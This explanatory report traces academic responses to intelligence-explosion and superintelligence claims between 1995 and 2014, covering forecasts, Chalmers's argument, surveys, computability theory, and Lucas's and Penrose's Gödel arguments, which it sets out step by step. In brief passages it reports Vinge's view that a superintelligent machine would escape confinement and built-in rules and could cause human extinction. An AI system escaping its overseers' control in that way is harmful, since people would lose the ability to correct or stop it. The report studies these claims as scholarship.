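# How theoretical computer scientists responded to superintelligence claims, 1995 to 2014

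## What claims were researchers responding to?

A superintelligence is a system whose intellectual abilities far exceed those of the best humans. From the 1960s onwards, a few statisticians, roboticists and science-fiction writers argued that people would build one within decades. They expected it to come suddenly, because once machines could design machines better than people can, each generation would produce a more capable successor. This rapid rise is called an intelligence explosion. Between about 1995 and 2014, logicians, computer scientists, cognitive scientists and philosophers of computation examined the claim, and many of them rejected it. They based their objections on theorems about what no program can do, the resources that computation requires, and the view that intelligence needs a body and a society. Some of the same theory now appears in research on alignment, the attempt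 to make AI systems pursue what their designers or users intend.

This report starts in 1995 because of two texts published shortly before. *The Coming Technological Singularity* (Vinge, 1993) made the superintelligence claim widely known, and a year later the mathematical physicist Roger Penrose published *Shadows of the Mind*, a book-length argument from mathematical logic that no computer can reproduce human thought. The report ends in 2014, when the Oxford philosopher Nick Bostrom published *Superintelligence*, a book largely about how to control a superintelligent machine and much less about whether one could exist. Deep learning, the training of neural networks with many layers, had its first large successes only in the last few years of the period, in speech and image recognition. So nearly all the objectors and their opponents wrote without a general-purpose learned system to argue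 about.

### Good's argument and the speed argument

The oldest version of the claim comes from Good, a British statistician who had broken codes alongside Alan Turing during the war. *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (Good, 1965) defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that far surpasses every human at all intellectual activities. Because designing machines is one of those activities, Good argued, such a machine could design better machines, leading to an "intelligence explosion" that would leave human intelligence far behind. He thought it more likely than not that someone would build one before the end of the twentieth century. In a sentence that Vinge quotes, Good wrote that it would be "the last invention that man need ever make", provided it was "docile enough to tell us how to keep it under control".

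Being able to design better machines than people can does not by itself show that a machine can design one better than itself. In *The Singularity*, the philosopher David Chalmers (2010) supplies the missing step. Humans designed the first such machine, so it is no more intelligent than the best machine humans can design. Because it is a better designer than humans, it can design a machine more intelligent than that, and therefore more intelligent than itself. Chalmers then applies the same reasoning to each successor.

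Good gave no rate. Solomonoff (1985), in *The time scale of artificial intelligence*, did, by swapping "better" for something an engineer can measure, the computing power that a dollar buys. Ray Solomonoff, who worked on the mathematics of inductive inference, took the cost of computing to halve every four years under the efforts of the existing community of computer scientists. Now let some of the computer scientists be machines. Write $c$ for the size of the whole community (with $c=1$ for the humans at the start), $x$ for the computing power per dollar, and $R$ for yearly spending on artificial researchers, scaled so that $R=1$ would buy one extra community's worth in a year at the starting price. Then

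$$\frac{dc}{dt} = Rx, \qquad \frac{d\ln x}{dt} = Ac, \qquad A = \frac{\ln 2}{4} \approx 0.173.$$

Money buys researchers at the going price, and the more researchers there are, the faster the price falls. Together the two equations give

$$\frac{dc}{dt} = \frac{A}{2}(c^2-1) + R.$$

The quantity in Solomonoff's model reaches infinity on a particular date because it grows in proportion to its own square. If it grew in proportion to itself, like money at compound interest, it would be finite on every date. The model reaches infinity in under five years if $R=1$, in about eleven if $R=0.1$, and in a little over 21 if $R=0.01$, so cutting the budget a hundredfold delays that date by less than two decades.

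Solomonoff's preferred case was $R=0.1$. He guessed that hardware with the power of a human brain cost ten million dollars in 1985. Ten thousand such machines, roughly equivalent to the computer science community, would have cost 100 billion dollars that year and about 100 million forty years later. Spending ten million dollars a year on them gives the eleven-year figure. He did not take the infinity literally, since infinities of this sort usually mean that the equations have stopped applying. He predicted only that the research community would grow at least a hundredfold in those eleven years.

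A simpler version of the speed argument became better known. Yudkowsky (1996), in a post to the Extropians mailing list, put it in four lines; Eliezer Yudkowsky was later a central figure in alignment research. Suppose that doubling the speed of computers takes researchers two years of work, and that the researchers are themselves programs, which start out thinking at human speed. The first doubling takes two calendar years. The researchers now think twice as fast, so their next two years of work (two "subjective" years) fit into one calendar year, the next two into six months, and so on:

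$$2 + 1 + \tfrac12 + \tfrac14 + \dots = 4.$$

After $n$ doublings, $4(1-2^{-n})$ years have passed. After ten doublings, the machines are 1,024 times faster and about 34 hours remain until the four-year mark. After twenty, they are a million times faster and two minutes remain.

The arithmetic is correct, but the conclusion depends on the assumption that each doubling takes the same two years of thought. If each one took twice as much thought as the one before, speed would keep doubling every two calendar years, as it had when humans did the work. The economist Robin Hanson had raised a similar doubt in the same exchange, suggesting that getting smarter might become harder so quickly that smarter beings would take longer to do it. Yudkowsky answered that faster hardware alone would more than make up for any such difficulty, but that is true only if the difficulty doesn't also apply to making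 faster hardware. Chalmers notes that Yudkowsky's later work does not endorse the argument from hardware trends.

Chalmers also separates the speed explosion from the intelligence explosion, since either could happen without the other. To illustrate why a faster mind need not be a better one, Vinge imagines a dog's mind running at enormous speed and asks whether a thousand years of "doggy living" would add up to any human insight. The two explosions can also combine. If every generation is twice as fast as the last and 10% more intelligent, then on the four-year schedule both speed and intelligence would pass every finite level if physics set no limits.

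### Forecasts from hardware

Vernor Vinge, a mathematician at San Diego State University and a science-fiction novelist, wrote his essay for a NASA-sponsored symposium. In it he named four routes to greater-than-human intelligence: computers that become intelligent in their own right, large networks that do so together with their users, very close links between people and computers, and biological improvement of the human brain. The first three depend on hardware, and Vinge used its steady improvement to estimate a date, writing that he would be surprised if the event came before 2005 or after 2030. He called it "the Singularity" because existing models of the future would fail beyond it. He was much more pessimistic than Good, arguing that such a machine would not be anyone's tool, that neither confinement nor built-in rules would control it safely, and that human extinction was possible.

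Vinge described what might happen if his prediction was wrong. If Penrose was right, or the philosopher John Searle, who held that running a program never amounts to understanding, then hardware improvement might level off in the early 2000s because engineers would be unable to automate the increasingly complex work of designing chips. He also reported that specialists at a 1992 workshop disagreed about how close computers were to matching the brain's computing power. One minority thought the largest computers were within a factor of a thousand. The majority expected parity in ten to forty years. Another minority suspected that single neurons do far more computing than generally believed, which could leave the machines short by a factor of ten billion.

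Hans Moravec, a roboticist at Carnegie Mellon University, had supplied the majority's figure, and Moravec (1998), *When will computer hardware match the human brain?*, explains how he got such numbers. He started with the retina because engineers had written programs that do roughly the same job. The retina detects edges and motion at about a million points, ten times a second. A robot vision program needs about 100 instructions for each detection, so matching the retina takes 1,000 million instructions per second. The brain is about 100,000 times as large, so matching it takes 100 million million instructions per second, or $10^{14}$. Moravec expected cheap machines to reach that speed in the 2020s. As a check, he considered Deep Blue, the chess computer that beat Garry Kasparov in 1997. It had about a thirtieth of this power when playing chess, and Moravec found it plausible that a human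 brain uses its power with about that efficiency when it plays chess. This check is weak because he had no independent measure of the efficiency.

In *Robot Predictions Evolution*, Moravec (2004) recalls raising his estimate of the computing power needed to match the human brain from $10^{12}$ operations per second in the early 1970s to $10^{13}$ in the mid-1980s, when he scaled up from the retina by number of neurons, and $10^{14}$ in the 1990s, when he scaled up by volume instead. Although the estimate rose a hundredfold in two decades, his last two predicted dates for machines to reach that level both fall between 2020 and 2030. If computing power doubles every eighteen months, underestimating the requirement by a factor of 100 delays the predicted date by ten years, and underestimating it by a factor of ten billion delays it by about fifty.

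Ray Kurzweil, an inventor and the most widely read of these forecasters, generalised the trend. In *The Law of Accelerating Returns*, Kurzweil (2001) argued that technology, like biological evolution, uses the products of each stage to make the next, so the rate of progress increases. His evidence was a chart of 49 calculating machines from across the twentieth century. Computing speed per dollar doubled every three years up to 1950, then every two years until 1966, and every year by the time he wrote. In *The Law of Accelerating Returns Revisited*, the appendix to his book *The Singularity Is Near*, Kurzweil (2005) used the curve to predict dates. He assumed that one brain performs $10^{16}$ calculations per second, a hundred times Moravec's figure, and expected a thousand dollars to buy that much computing speed around 2023 and the equivalent of ten billion brains around 2049.

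Kurzweil knew that growth in proportion to a square leads to infinity, as in Solomonoff's model, but he chose not to use such a model because matter and energy appear to be finite. His "Singularity" is a period of finite but extremely fast change, which looks like a rupture only to people who have not merged with the technology. Critics of "the singularity" might therefore be attacking Kurzweil's trend lines, Vinge's limit on prediction or Good's chain of designers, and a sound objection to one of these may not apply to the others.

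In *How Long Before Superintelligence?*, Bostrom (1998) drew on the same material to argue that superhuman AI would arrive within the first third of the twenty-first century. He defined superintelligence as an intellect much smarter than the best human brains in practically every field, including social skills and general wisdom, and much of the later literature uses a similar definition. Like Moravec and Kurzweil, he had to explain where the software would come from, which was the weakest part of the forecasts. In a 2001 reply to the computer scientist Jaron Lanier, reproduced in the forum post *Is Ray Kurzweil's prediction accuracy still being tracked?*, Kurzweil dated brain-scale hardware for a thousand dollars to 2020 and the software to around 2030, but the software date was not based on a comparable curve. Chalmers thought software was by far the bigger bottleneck and gave little weight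 to hardware extrapolation.

### Chalmers's argument, premise by premise

In 2010, Chalmers removed the trend lines from the argument and wrote down its premises, so that anyone who rejected the conclusion would have to say which premise was false. The article drew 26 commentaries in a journal symposium, and most of the later objections are easiest to classify by the premise they apply to.

He uses three labels. AI is machine intelligence at least equal to an average human's. AI+ exceeds the most intelligent human. AI++, or superintelligence, exceeds the most intelligent human by at least the margin that separates that human from a mouse. The argument then runs:

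1. The equivalence premise: people will create AI before long.
2. The extension premise: once AI exists, AI+ will follow soon after.
3. The amplification premise: once AI+ exists, AI++ will follow soon after.

Chalmers concluded that AI++, his term for superintelligence, will exist before too long. In his argument, "before long" means within centuries and "soon after" means within decades, which are much looser timescales than Vinge's or Kurzweil's. He would have been surprised to see human-level AI within thirty years, and put its chance of arriving before 2100 at somewhat over one half.

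Each premise also carries the qualification "absent defeaters". Chalmers uses "defeater" to mean anything that stops intelligent systems from using a capacity they have to create other intelligent systems, such as a nuclear war or a decision not to go ahead. If the term covered anything that prevented superintelligence, the conclusion would amount to the empty claim that superintelligence will come unless something prevents it. A proof that machines lack the required capacity would make a premise false rather than count as a defeater.

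Chalmers gives two arguments for the equivalence premise. The first is based on brain emulation, which means simulating a brain's internal processes in enough detail to reproduce its patterns of behaviour. Its premises are that the brain is a machine (a system of parts that obey laws), that people will be able to emulate it before long, and that an emulation that behaves as the brain does counts as AI. The second argument is that evolution produced human-level intelligence without foresight, so designers with foresight should be able to do it faster. In *The Singularity: A Reply*, his response to the commentaries, Chalmers demoted the evolutionary argument to a supporting role. Evolution may have needed more complexity than anyone can reproduce, or extraordinary luck, and observers who exist only because of that luck are badly placed to notice it.

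Chalmers measures intelligence by behaviour alone to avoid disputes about consciousness. He argues that a machine that produces superintelligent outputs will transform the world whether or not it understands anything. This sets aside Searle's objection without answering it. Penrose's objection is different, because he held that a computer could not even match what people do.

The extension premise depends on what Chalmers calls extendible methods, which people can easily improve to produce more intelligent systems. Ordinary reproduction produces human-level intelligence but is not extendible. Brain emulation may not be either, since making a copy more faithful does not make it more intelligent than the original. But programmers can usually improve a program, and learning algorithms and artificial evolution leave similar room for improvement. Even if emulation came first, fast copies of human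 researchers would help in the search for an extendible method. An opponent could reply that human intelligence is at or near the limit of what is possible, or that humans can create intelligence up to their own level but no higher, but Chalmers finds neither reply very plausible.

The amplification premise formalizes Good's argument. Chalmers calls the first machine more intelligent than its creator AI₁, calls the creator AI₀, and lets δ be the difference in intelligence between them. Each later machine is built by the one before it and exceeds it by at least δ. If every machine can build the next, enough steps of at least δ add up to superintelligence. Chalmers lets δ be a ratio where needed, to rule out steps that never add up to much. For example, if AI++ means a hundred times human intelligence and each generation gains 10%, 49 generations suffice. The "soon after" depends on a further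 assumption, that these machines will run on hardware much faster than a brain.

The rest of Chalmers's argument follows logically, except that he has to assume that a gain in a designer's intelligence yields at least as large a gain in what it can design. He calls this assumption the proportionality thesis and says it is the most promising place to attack the argument.

For readers who doubt that intelligence is one measurable thing, Chalmers replaced it with some capacity G such that systems with more G are proportionately better at making systems with more G. Programming ability might be one such capacity. If people can build a machine with more G than they have, G explodes, and so does any ability H that reliably rises with G. The argument keeps its form, but somebody then has to show that the abilities people care about do rise with G. Skill at science might, but Chalmers was less sure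 about happiness or wisdom.

### Computability, proof and cost

The technical objections draw on a few results, most of them from the 1930s. A Turing machine, which Alan Turing described in 1936, is the standard abstract model of a computer. It has a tape of squares, each blank or holding one symbol, a head that reads one square at a time, and a finite table of rules. For a given state and symbol, a rule specifies which symbol to write, whether to move one square left or right, and which state to enter next. De Mol (2018), in *Turing Machines*, describes a machine with four working states that adds two numbers. Each number is represented by a row of strokes, one more than the number itself, so zero is a single stroke. To add 3 and 4, the machine starts with four strokes, a gap and five strokes. It erases the first stroke, moves right to the gap and fills it, then moves back and erases one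 more stroke, leaving eight strokes, which represent 7.

Turing also showed that a single "universal" machine can imitate any other machine, given that machine's rule table on its tape. Programs are therefore texts, and one program can take another, or itself, as input. A Turing machine has an endless tape and no time limit. Ordinary computers have limited memory and running time, so they cannot compute anything that Turing machines cannot.

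According to the Church–Turing thesis, whatever can be calculated by following rules can be calculated by a Turing machine. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Church-Turing Thesis* defines "following rules" as carrying out a finite list of exact instructions that a person with pencil and paper could complete in a finite number of steps, with no insight or ingenuity. An example is filling in a truth table to check whether a logical formula is always true. The thesis links an informal idea to a formal one, so it is not the kind of statement that has an ordinary mathematical proof. The evidence for it is that the many serious attempts to define rule-following calculation all pick out the same class of functions. The thesis is about what a person can calculate by rote, and it leaves open whether some physical process or human insight could compute more than a Turing machine.

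Some tasks are impossible for every Turing machine. The best-known is the halting problem, which is to determine whether a given program will eventually stop or run for ever on a given input. Suppose a program H always did this correctly. We could then build a program D that takes the text of any program p and runs H to determine whether p stops when given its own text. If H outputs "stops", D loops for ever, and if H outputs "runs for ever", D stops. When D is given its own text, it does the opposite of whatever H outputs about it. H is therefore wrong about D, which contradicts the assumption that H is always correct, so no such H exists.

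Logicians call such a class of questions undecidable, meaning that no single method can answer every question in it correctly. People can still prove that a particular program stops, such as one that prints one word and quits.

Gödel's first incompleteness theorem is about formal systems, which are sets of axioms and rules of inference so exact that a program can check any proof in them. Every consistent formal system that includes a modest amount of arithmetic has a sentence of arithmetic that it neither proves nor refutes. The halting problem helps explain why, because "Program p never stops on input x" can be translated into a sentence about numbers. Suppose a system F proved or refuted every such sentence and was never wrong. A program could then list F's proofs until it reached the answer for p and x, and that program would be H, which cannot exist. So if F is never wrong about halting,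 some program runs forever although F contains no proof that it does.

Kurt Gödel's original proof, from 1931, used a sentence G about a formal system F that in effect reads "F does not prove G". If F is consistent, it does not prove G, so G is true. (Showing that F also does not refute G requires a slightly stronger assumption, which J. B. Rosser removed in 1936 by choosing a different sentence.) Adding G to F as a new axiom only produces a new system with an unprovable sentence of its own. The philosopher J. R. Lucas, and later Penrose, argued that a human mathematician can see that G is true even though a machine limited to F cannot prove it. Their argument depends heavily on the condition that F is consistent.

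Complexity theory studies how long programs take to do the tasks they can do. The class P contains the yes-or-no questions that some program answers in polynomial time, meaning that the number of steps grows no faster than a fixed power of the length of the input. One example is whether a list is in alphabetical order. The class NP contains the questions for which a "yes" comes with evidence that a program can check in polynomial time. One such question is whether some of the numbers 14, 23, 31, 42, 58 and 67 add up to 123. Anyone shown 14, 42 and 67 can check the answer in seconds, but finding a selection that works can take much longer. Six numbers allow only 64 selections, but sixty allow about $10^{18}$, and a computer that tried a billion a second would need 36 years to try them all. Faster methods exist, but the running time of every known method grows exponentially on the worst inputs.

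This subset-sum problem is NP-complete, which means that it is in NP and that every other problem in NP can be translated into it in polynomial time. Thousands of problems in scheduling, routing and circuit design are also NP-complete. A fast method for any one of them would give a fast method for all of NP, and P and NP would be the same class. Most computer scientists believe that the two classes differ, but nobody has proved it. Unlike the halting problem, every problem in NP can be solved by exhaustive search, given enough time.

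NP-completeness also concerns the worst case. If the sixty numbers are all below a thousand, a program can go through them one at a time, keeping a table of the totals they can make, and finish in a few million steps.

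## Who replied, where, and how sceptical were they?

For decades, few academics replied to Good's argument. Chalmers, quoted in Awret's *Introduction* (2012), said that most of the discussion had taken place on internet forums, in popular books and at workshops of the Singularity Institute, a small independent organisation. He thought the idea's speculative flavour might have put academics off. Between 2008 and 2014 more academics joined in, but they were mostly AI researchers and philosophers. Specialists in computability and complexity, whose theorems set the known limits on what programs can do, hardly took part.

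### A panel of AI researchers

In 2008 Eric Horvitz of Microsoft Research, then president of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI), set up a panel on the long-term future of the field. He chaired it with Bart Selman of Cornell University. In its announcement, AAAI named Good and Vinge and asked the panel to respond to the worry that people could lose control of intelligent machines.

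The panel had 25 members, including the chairs. Most were well-known AI researchers, such as Tom Mitchell, Barbara Grosz, Andrew Ng and Sebastian Thrun. After several months of email and telephone discussion, 19 of them met for two days in February 2009 at Asilomar in California. Molecular biologists had met there in 1975 to discuss the risks of recombinant DNA. The chairs liked the association but thought the situations were very different, because the biologists had met during a moratorium on their own experiments. Wallach and Allen (2009) noted in *More on the AAAI Presidential Panel on Long-Term AI Futures*, a post on their machine ethics blog, that nobody from the field of machine ethics attended.

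In their interim report, *AAAI Presidential Panel on Long-Term AI Futures*, Horvitz and Selman (2009) described "overall skepticism" about an intelligence explosion, a "coming singularity" and any large-scale loss of control. They didn't say how many panel members were sceptical. At least one, David McAllester, was not. He chaired the subgroup on the pace and control of AI, and has said he considers it inevitable that machines will design better versions of themselves.

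Horvitz and Selman wrote that the subgroup wanted to tell the public how unlikely the radical outcomes were and to share "the rationale for the overall comfort of scientists", but they did not explain that rationale. They cited no theorem, no hardware limit and no argument about bodies or understanding. The closest they came to giving a reason was to remark that AI scientists found progress "somewhat disappointing in its pace". Slow progress is some evidence that human-level AI is far off, but it is much weaker evidence about what would happen once machines could do AI research, which is the part of the argument that Good added. Some panelists wanted a better definition of "intelligence explosion" and technical work on how likely one was, so they evidently considered the question open.

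About five years later, Selman described a change of mind in a set of slides, *Intelligence Explosion*. He recalled that the panel had seen a need for careful study but no great urgency, and had found the warnings from outside AI too alarmist. Since then, "a good fraction of AI researchers" had come to see human-level AI and beyond as approaching. His main reason was that machine perception had started to work. For decades, researchers had written planning and reasoning programs that assumed something else would supply a description of their surroundings. With working perception, researchers could use those programs in the physical world. He also pointed to deep learning. Its core ideas dated from the mid-1980s but needed several orders of magnitude more data and computing power, and he took its success as evidence for Moravec's view that hardware had been the obstacle. Many researchers had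 given up on neural networks by then, and he noted that the field had not expected the advance.

The researchers Selman described had extrapolated from slow progress, and they revised their forecast when progress sped up. The panel had not published an objection based on a theorem, which would still have held as machine vision improved.

### Essays and their venues

Awret and Chalmers planned the *Journal of Consciousness Studies* symposium at the closing party of a 2010 consciousness conference in Tucson. They wanted commentaries from philosophers, AI researchers, science-fiction writers, futurists and others, and received enough for two issues, both dated 2012.

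In his reply, Chalmers sorted the 26 articles by attitude. About four endorsed the claim that an intelligence explosion is likely, about eleven leaned that way or discussed it sympathetically, three were mildly sceptical and about seven were wholly sceptical. These add up to 25 because his tally omits an article on consciousness by the philosopher Richard Brown. Two articles had two authors each, so there were 28 contributors, who can be counted by field using Chalmers's lists of names.

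| Authors' field | Endorse | Sympathetic | Mildly sceptical | Wholly sceptical | Not placed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI research (8) | 3 | 3 | 0 | 2 | 0 |
| Philosophy (9) | 0 | 5 | 2 | 1 | 1 |
| Other (11) | 1 | 5 | 1 | 4 | 0 |

The last row has one person each from cultural studies, cybernetics, economics, mathematics, neuroscience, physics, psychiatry and psychology, plus two writers and a researcher at the Singularity Institute.

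Six of the eight AI researchers who wrote for this symposium were favourable, whereas the AAAI panel had been mostly sceptical three years before. Selection probably explains much of the difference. Three of the six, Marcus Hutter, Jürgen Schmidhuber and Ben Goertzel, were working on general-purpose AI of their own design, which few of their colleagues did at the time. The tally is therefore a poor guide to opinion in the field.

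Chalmers wanted critics to say which premise they rejected. By his own account he only partly succeeded, since just three of the seven wholehearted sceptics engaged with the premises in detail. Selmer Bringsjord argued from computability theory, and Drew McDermott from limits on how far any method can be extended. The third, the cultural theorist Arkady Plotnitsky, attacked the equivalence premise, arguing that the brain may be too complex to emulate before long and that no simulation can follow its microphysical processes arbitrarily closely. Chalmers replied that he expected simulations of individual cells and their connections by the end of this century. He allowed another century for whatever else inside neurons matters and a third for the body and its surroundings, but admitted that these were "seat-of-the-pants estimates". The reply is a reasonable defence of his own premise, which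 says "within centuries", but it doesn't support the claims of Vinge or Kurzweil, who expected the event within decades.

Chalmers judged that the other four, Igor Aleksander, Susan Greenfield, Francis Heylighen and Chris Nunn, expressed doubt without really addressing the argument. Greenfield feared that AI would leave out understanding, Heylighen embodiment, and Nunn culture. Chalmers was mildly disappointed that no commentator concentrated on the proportionality thesis, the assumption he had recommended as a target. Awret is a little kinder to the critics in his summary, because he credits Aleksander with arguing that more intelligence may bring diminishing returns in design ability.

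Two contributors thought the subject was a distraction. McDermott considered environmental catastrophe and nuclear war more important, and the philosopher Daniel Dennett said the same of society's dependence on the internet. Chalmers answered that even a 1% chance of an intelligence explosion within a century would justify having at least a hundred people think hard about it, which would still leave thousands to work on the internet and millions to work on the environment.

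In a second collection, *Singularity Hypotheses*, critics and advocates replied to each other. Eden, Moor and colleagues invited computer scientists, physicists, philosophers, biologists and economists to write peer-reviewed essays and commentaries, and Springer published the book in April 2013. *The Singularity Hypothesis*, a contents page from co-editor Eric Steinhart, lists twenty chapters and 21 short replies. The six chapters in the final part, "Skepticism", each have at least one reply, and Vinge answered three of these chapters. Kurzweil replied to the forecaster Theodore Modis, who had written that the singularity cannot happen, and Yudkowsky replied to a chapter predicting a slowdown. Bringsjord, writing with Alexander Bringsjord and Paul Bello, contributed a reply to Schmidhuber and a chapter calling belief in the singularity "fideistic", meaning based on faith.

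Horvitz and Selman's *Interim Report from the Panel Chairs* (2012), one of the sceptical chapters, reprints the AAAI panel's 2009 findings, as the final report had still not been issued. In his reply, the AI researcher Itamar Arel argued that the findings reflected the field's disappointment that a breakthrough had not come. He thought one might come fairly soon, named deep learning among the promising lines of work, and warned that dismissing the possibility could prove a historic mistake. Vinge's response was milder. He agreed with the panel that better collaboration between people and machines was important, and thought it the most important measure for a good outcome.

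The gerontologist Aubrey de Grey endorsed *Singularity Hypotheses* on Springer's page for the book, regretting only that nobody in it had discussed whether the self-improvement an intelligence explosion requires might be provably impossible, as a general solution to the halting problem is. He added that there might be too little to say about it yet.

Theoretical computer scientists would normally publish a theorem about superintelligence at STOC or FOCS, the field's two main annual conferences, or in a theory journal. A few general web searches found no paper on superintelligence in any of these venues. This is weak evidence, because a year-by-year search of the proceedings and journals could still find one. At least one theorist, Wiedermann (2012), published elsewhere. *A Computability Argument Against Superintelligence* uses computability theory to argue that superintelligence is out of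 reach. It appeared in the journal *Cognitive Computation*, after an earlier version at a 2011 meeting on computing and philosophy in York.

Computer scientists also discussed the question in more general settings, usually without theorems. Ernest Davis contributed to *ACM Ubiquity's Singularity Symposium* (2014), a series of essays in a magazine of the Association for Computing Machinery. Davis (2013), in *The Singularity and the State of the Art in Artificial Intelligence*, argued that superhuman general intelligence was not imminent, because programs were far below people at vision, language and especially reasoning about the real world. This argument, like the AAAI panel's remark about pace, concerns timing. Members of the AAAI panel presented their conclusions in a one-hour session in 2009 at IJCAI, the main international AI conference. In 2013 the conference held a ninety-minute panel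 subtitled "What If We Succeed?", chaired by Stuart Russell, co-author of the field's standard textbook. Bryson (2013), in *IJCAI 2013 Panel*, lists the speakers, including Anders Sandberg of Bostrom's institute at Oxford and Thrun from the earlier panel, and remembers the discussion as "intense but cordial".

### What the polls measured

A poll can include people who would not write an essay on the subject, provided they answer. At AI@50, a 2006 conference at Dartmouth College for the field's fiftieth anniversary, the organisers asked when machines would first be able to simulate every aspect of human intelligence. Of the 123 people who voted, 50 chose "more than 50 years" and another 50 chose "never". Müller and Bostrom (2016) first published these results in *Future Progress in Artificial Intelligence*, alongside a larger survey of their own.

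Müller and Bostrom ran their survey in 2012 and 2013. They avoided the terms "human-level" and "singularity" and asked about "high-level machine intelligence", defined as a machine that can do most human jobs at least as well as an ordinary person. Respondents gave the years by which they thought there was a 10%, 50% and 90% chance that such a machine would exist. They then estimated how likely machines were to greatly surpass every human in most professions within two years, and within thirty years, of its arrival.

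The invitations went to four groups. The first had attended a 2011 conference on the Philosophy and Theory of AI in Thessaloniki, which Müller organised. He and Bostrom describe its participants as mostly theory-minded and often critical of claims that AI will advance easily. The second had attended two conferences on artificial general intelligence in Oxford. The other two were the members of the Greek AI association and the hundred most-cited living authors in AI.

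| Group | Invited | Answered | 50% chance by (median) | 90% chance by (median) | Chance of superintelligence within 30 years after (median) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Philosophy and Theory of AI | 88 | 43 | 2048 | 2080 | 60% |
| Artificial general intelligence | 111 | 72 | 2040 | 2065 | 90% |
| Greek AI association | 250 | 26 | 2050 | 2093 | 55% |
| Most-cited authors | 100 | 29 | 2050 | 2070 | 50% |
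| All | 549 | 170 | 2040 | 2075 | 75% |

The theory-minded group was no more sceptical than the most-cited authors. Its median date for an even chance of high-level machine intelligence was two years earlier, and it thought superintelligence somewhat more likely to follow. It also put an average of 18% on an existential catastrophe, against 8% among the most-cited authors. The median probability of superintelligence arriving within two years of high-level machine intelligence was 15% or less in every group. A third of all respondents thought embodied systems would contribute to high-level machine intelligence, and Müller and Bostrom found no sign that they expected it later than the others did.

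It is doubtful how far the overall figures represent expert opinion. People at the two general-intelligence conferences gave 42% of the answers, and they were by far the most confident that superintelligence would follow. *Expert and Non-Expert Opinion about Technological Unemployment* (2017), a later survey, makes a similar complaint and counts only the 29 most-cited authors as leading experts. The medians also leave out anyone who answered "never", which 28 people did for the 90% question and seven for the 50% question. Some respondents may not have taken the form very seriously. About 18% ticked a box saying that no method would ever contribute to high-level machine intelligence, yet only 4% said that it would never have a 50% chance of existing.

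The strongest sceptics may not have replied. The philosopher Hubert Dreyfus, a critic of AI since the 1960s and a keynote speaker at the Thessaloniki conference, refused to take part. He called the questionnaire biased and wrote that talk of imminent superintelligence "shows no understanding of the failure of all work in AI." To test whether sceptics were less likely to reply, Müller and Bostrom pressed 28 non-respondents, and three then answered. The two most-cited authors among the three expected high-level machine intelligence earlier than their group's median, but three answers are too few to settle the question.

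### Objections that advocates set aside

Critics seldom used the theoretical objections, and advocates dealt with them quickly. In *Intelligence Explosion: Evidence and Import*, a chapter of *Singularity Hypotheses*, Luke Muehlhauser and Anna Salamon of the Singularity Institute listed well-known critics whose arguments, they held, do not bear on whether people can build AI: Lucas, Dreyfus, Searle, the philosopher Ned Block, Penrose, and the cognitive scientists Timothy van Gelder and Robert Port.

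For Searle and Block this is fair, because neither objection implies a limit on what a machine can do. Block imagined a machine that holds a sensible conversation by looking up every reply in an enormous table, and concluded that behaving intelligently is not enough to be intelligent.

Van Gelder and Port held that thinking is better described as continuous change, of the kind physicists model with differential equations, than as step-by-step manipulation of symbols. Computers routinely approximate continuous systems, such as the weather, so this view of the mind rules out AI only if no approximation is good enough. Showing that would take a further argument, such as Plotnitsky's.

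Dreyfus's objection is harder to dismiss. He argued that people act intelligently by drawing on bodily skills and a sense of what is relevant, which nobody can write down as rules. This is a claim about what machines will fail to do, and his answer to Müller and Bostrom shows that he thought it counted against AI itself. Chalmers replied to objections of this type that designers can give an AI a body and a society, or simulate them. His reply defends the claim that AI is possible, but he conceded that providing these may take more resources than simulating a brain alone, which was part of the reason for his third century. The objection therefore still matters to anyone who predicts a date for AI. Fisher and Severini (2025), in *Making AI Inevitable*, consider the choice of time frame one of the main non-technical disagreements between people who expect AI to transform society and people who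 don't.

The dismissal does not work against Lucas and Penrose as it stands. If they are right about human mathematicians, no program will meet Good's definition, which requires matching the best humans at every intellectual activity. An advocate can reply, as Chalmers did to Bringsjord, that if human brains use some process beyond computation, engineers might use it too, and the result would still be artificial. But the forecasts by Solomonoff, Moravec and Kurzweil all measure progress in computing power, and a machine built on unknown physics need not follow their curves. Its makers also could not count on being able to speed it up or copy it like a program. To keep those forecasts, an advocate has to show that the argument from Gödel's theorem is wrong.

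## Does Gödel's theorem show that machines cannot match human mathematicians?

Others used Gödel's theorem to argue against thinking machines before Penrose did. Koellner (2018), in *On the Question of Whether the Mind Can Be Mechanized, I*, traces the argument to a 1956 article by Ernest Nagel and James Newman and to a talk that Lucas gave in 1959. Suppose an engineer shows Lucas a machine and says it equals him at mathematics. If the machine's output is that of a consistent formal system F, Lucas can construct the Gödel sentence G for F and see that it is true, although the machine will never prove it. He can do the same with any other machine.

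The argument assumes that Lucas can "see" that G is true. He can prove that if F is consistent then G is true, but F can prove that too. To conclude that G is true, he has to know that F is consistent. Chalmers (1995) points out in *Minds, Machines, and Mathematics* that a system with a human mathematician's abilities might be as complicated as a brain, and that there is no reason to expect that anyone could establish its consistency by examining it.

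In a 1951 lecture, Gödel himself drew the weaker conclusion that either human mathematical ability exceeds that of every machine, or there are mathematical truths that no human could ever prove. Suppose that some machine produces exactly the statements that an ideal human mathematician could prove. All of them are true, so by the incompleteness theorem the machine fails to produce some mathematical truth, and the ideal mathematician cannot prove it either. Gödel believed that humans do exceed every machine, but he did not claim to have proved it. He expected a proof only after someone had resolved the paradoxes that arise when a concept such as truth applies to itself, as in "This sentence is false".

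Koellner checked this reasoning by writing it out in a formal theory of truth, machine proof and ideal human proof. His assumptions were generous to Lucas. The ideal mathematician knows every truth of elementary logic, including those with more symbols than there are particles in the observable universe. She also draws every consequence of what she knows, makes no mistakes and knows what she knows. The theory proves Gödel's either-or statement, but results by William Reinhardt and Timothy Carlson show that, without a further assumption, it cannot prove that she exceeds every machine.

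### Penrose's first argument

In *Shadows of the Mind* (1994), Penrose restated the argument in terms of programs. Let A be a program that takes the text of a program q and an input n, and stops only when it has established that q never stops on n.

1. Suppose that A is sound, meaning that whenever it stops, q really does run for ever on n. Suppose also that A captures every method mathematicians have for establishing such facts.
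2. Write a program k that takes any text n and runs A on the pair (n, n). Then k stops on n exactly when A establishes that program n never stops on its own text.
3. Give k its own text. If k stopped, A would have established that k never stops on this input, and A is sound, so k would not stop. Therefore k runs for ever.
4. Running k on its own text just means running A on the pair (k, k). So A runs for ever too, and never establishes what step 3 established.
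5. Mathematicians who know that A is sound can follow step 3, so they can establish it.
6. A therefore does not capture all their methods, which contradicts the supposition.

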